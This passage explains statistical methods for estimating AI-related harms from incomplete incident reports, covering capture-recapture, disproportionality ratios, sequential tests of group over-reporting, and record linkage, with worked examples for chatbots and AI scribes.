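Capture-recapture can correct a comparison between groups as well as a total. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) examines ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among people who were in the US military at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded yearly rate was 0.57 per 100,000 among those deployed to the Gulf and 0.38 among those who weren't, a ratio of 1.5. The lists of patients had missed a larger share of the deployed group's cases. After correction, the rates were 0.76 and 0.44, and the ratio rose to 1.7.

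The method assumes that being on one list doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other, and that every case has the same chance of being recorded. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of workplace deaths in Norway, cites earlier work showing that neither assumption can be tested directly. If cases on one list are more likely to be on the other, the lists overlap more than they would by chance, and the method underestimates the total number of cases.

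AI incident databases almost certainly have this problem. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on substantially overlapping sources, mostly news articles. In the example, 150 might be a good estimate of how many incidents made the news. Harms that no journalist covered could not enter either list, so the estimate would be 150 however many of them there were.

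Poor matching pushes the estimate up instead. If the analyst recognised only 10 of the 20 shared incidents, the estimate would double to 300. Matching is hard when databases describe incidents differently, and Agarwal and Nene found that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC have different data structures. The two errors could cancel out, but nobody would know whether they had.

A third list lets researchers check whether two others depend on each other, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three. But a third database built from the same news reports would miss the same harms. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) also shows that the standard models can be seriously biased when one source refers cases to another. An editor who looks for new incidents in a rival database would create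 this kind of dependence.

AI incidents also vary in size. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) deals with a similar problem by estimating the missing incidents and deaths from the number of deaths in each recorded incident and which reporting systems recorded it. An AI version would need the number of people harmed in each incident, but the AI Incident Database has no field for this.

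Capture-recapture would work best with lists compiled from different sources, such as hospital error reports and patients' complaints about the same AI scribe. Even then, the estimate would leave out errors that neither staff nor patients could notice.

### Comparing the mix of reports

Drug regulators have huge collections of side-effect reports and often no reliable count of how many people took each drug. They use *disproportionality analysis*, which asks whether a particular side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, explain the main versions. An invented example for chatbots might look like this:

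| Reports about | Self-harm | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| All other chatbots | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = (30 / 100) / (50 / 1,000) = 6

The *reporting odds ratio* compares odds instead of shares. Here it is (30 / 50) / (70 / 950), or 8.1. Under a common rule, a combination is worth investigating if it has at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

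The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) works well even when a brand is famous. If fame makes every kind of harm from chatbot X ten times as likely to reach the database, X has 300 self-harm reports out of 1,000 instead of 30 out of 100, and the PRR is still 6. The analyst also doesn't need to know how many people use X.

But the PRR doesn't measure risk. It would rise from 6 to 9.2 if self-harm linked to X doubled, if the press became twice as likely to cover those cases, or if X's maker halved all the other harms. In the last case, the PRR would rise even though X had become safer. Cutroneo and colleagues say that these ratios can't estimate how often a side effect happens or show that a drug caused it, and that someone must review the individual reports before drawing conclusions. They criticize the many published studies that still use the ratios to rank drugs by safety, a practice other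 researchers have called "pharmacovigilance syndrome".

Disproportionality analysis of AI incidents might help in choosing what to investigate. The AI Incident Database has enough entries to try it, though its editors' choice of topics affects the mix of harms it records.

### Testing whether one group reports too often

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a test for a different question, whether a system harms some users more than others. All the reports are about the same system, so its fame affects reporting in every group and largely cancels out when the groups are compared.

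The analyst must know what share of the users belongs to each group. Suppose teenagers are 8 per cent of a chatbot's users but file 14 per cent of the reports, which is 1.75 times their share. They might be at greater risk, or just more inclined to complain. To separate these, the analyst assumes a limit on how much groups differ in the number of reports they file per actual harm. If no group files more than 1.25 times the average, then:

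teenagers' risk / average risk ≥ 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4

The test runs again after every new report. The version that worked best overall keeps a score for each group, measuring the evidence that the group is over-represented. The score rises when a report comes from that group and falls when one doesn't, and the program raises an alarm once a score passes a limit. The limit is high enough to keep the chance of even one false alarm below a chosen level, however many groups and reports there are.

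Dai and colleagues tried the betting test on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after covid vaccination. They divided the reports into 29 groups by age and sex, and set the alarm for groups with more than twice their expected share. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were the group most at risk. The researchers already knew this when they chose what to test, so the experiment shows how quickly the test could have raised the alarm if someone had been looking for myocarditis.

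In the other, harder experiment, the researchers took 2019 mortgage data from three large US lenders and defined a harm as refusing a loan to someone whose debts were low relative to income. No complaints existed, so they simulated them, assuming in different runs that people with healthy finances were more likely, equally likely or less likely to complain. With 115 groups and an alarm set at 1.2 times the expected share, the betting test needed about 400 to 640 reports on average to flag a first group, whose true risk was about 1.7 times the average. With the alarm set at 1.8 times, it needed about 4,600 to 16,400 reports.

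The test's weak point is the limit it assumes on how much a group over-reports. When every rejected applicant in the simulation complained, justified or not, one group filed 2.3 times as many complaints per real harm as the average. With a limit of 2.3 instead of 1.25, the teenagers' ratio of 1.75 would show only that their risk was at least 0.76 times the average, which is no evidence of extra harm. In one setting, a faster version of the test flagged groups whose true risk averaged only 5 per cent above normal.

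The researchers' method needs individual complaints about one system, along with details of who complained. They say it isn't meant for catalogues of notable accidents, such as the AI Incident Database. A chatbot company with a complaints button and reliable figures on its users' ages could use the method. The test can't detect harm to a group that rarely complains, so a negative result wouldn't rule out harm.

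### Outcomes recorded whether or not anyone suspects AI

All these remedies rely on reports from people who suspected the product of causing harm. A more reliable approach is to use outcomes that someone records anyway, such as deaths, hospital admissions and insurance claims. A hospital records an admission whether or not the patient had been talking to a chatbot, so the reporting ratio between users and non-users should be close to 1.

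US vaccine researchers do this with the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which Miller and colleagues used as their source for true rates. According to *Incidence of Guillain-Barré Syndrome After COVID-19 Vaccination in the Vaccine Safety Datalink*, the datalink gives researchers access to the medical and vaccination records of about 10 million people aged 12 and over. From December 2020, researchers used it to monitor 23 serious outcomes every week after covid vaccination, and they counted cases whether or not anyone suspected the vaccine.

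An AI version would have to join a record of who used which system, and when, to a record of what happened to them. For an AI scribe, the hospital already holds both, so it would mainly need to mark in each patient's file whether the scribe was used and which version. For a chatbot, the company has the conversations and hospitals have the records of outcomes, so linking them would require a shared identifier and legal permission. Ethics boards let the covid vaccine researchers use patients' records without asking each person, partly because the study posed minimal risk. They might well be stricter about conversations on suicide held by a private company. Researchers could ask users for consent instead, but the people who agree may differ from those who don't.

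The outcome also has to be specific. A scribe's errors might put 5 extra patients in hospital for every 100,000 appointments. If 1,000 of every 100,000 patients would have been admitted anyway, an analyst counting all admissions would need about 62 million appointments with the scribe, and as many without it, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the errors all cause drug reactions, and only 5 patients per 100,000 would normally be admitted for one, an analyst counting only those admissions would need about 470,000 appointments of each kind.

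Linkage doesn't remove confounding, and hospital admissions are an imperfect measure of harm. A chatbot that persuades people in crisis to go to hospital would raise admissions while preventing harm. Deaths are less prone to this problem but rarer.

Researchers can also use a small linked sample to correct a much larger collection of reports. Suppose two AI scribes have been used equally, and staff have reported 80 harmful errors by scribe A and 40 by scribe B. Researchers check randomly chosen appointments against patients' records and find that staff reported 40 per cent of A's harmful errors and 10 per cent of B's. The corrected totals are 80 / 0.4 = 200 for A and 40 / 0.1 = 400 for B, which reverses the ranking.

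Those percentages are reliable only if the sample contains enough harms. Miller and colleagues estimated that VAERS captured 64 per cent of Guillain-Barré cases after human papillomavirus vaccination, but they based the true rate on a single case among 2.8 million doses.
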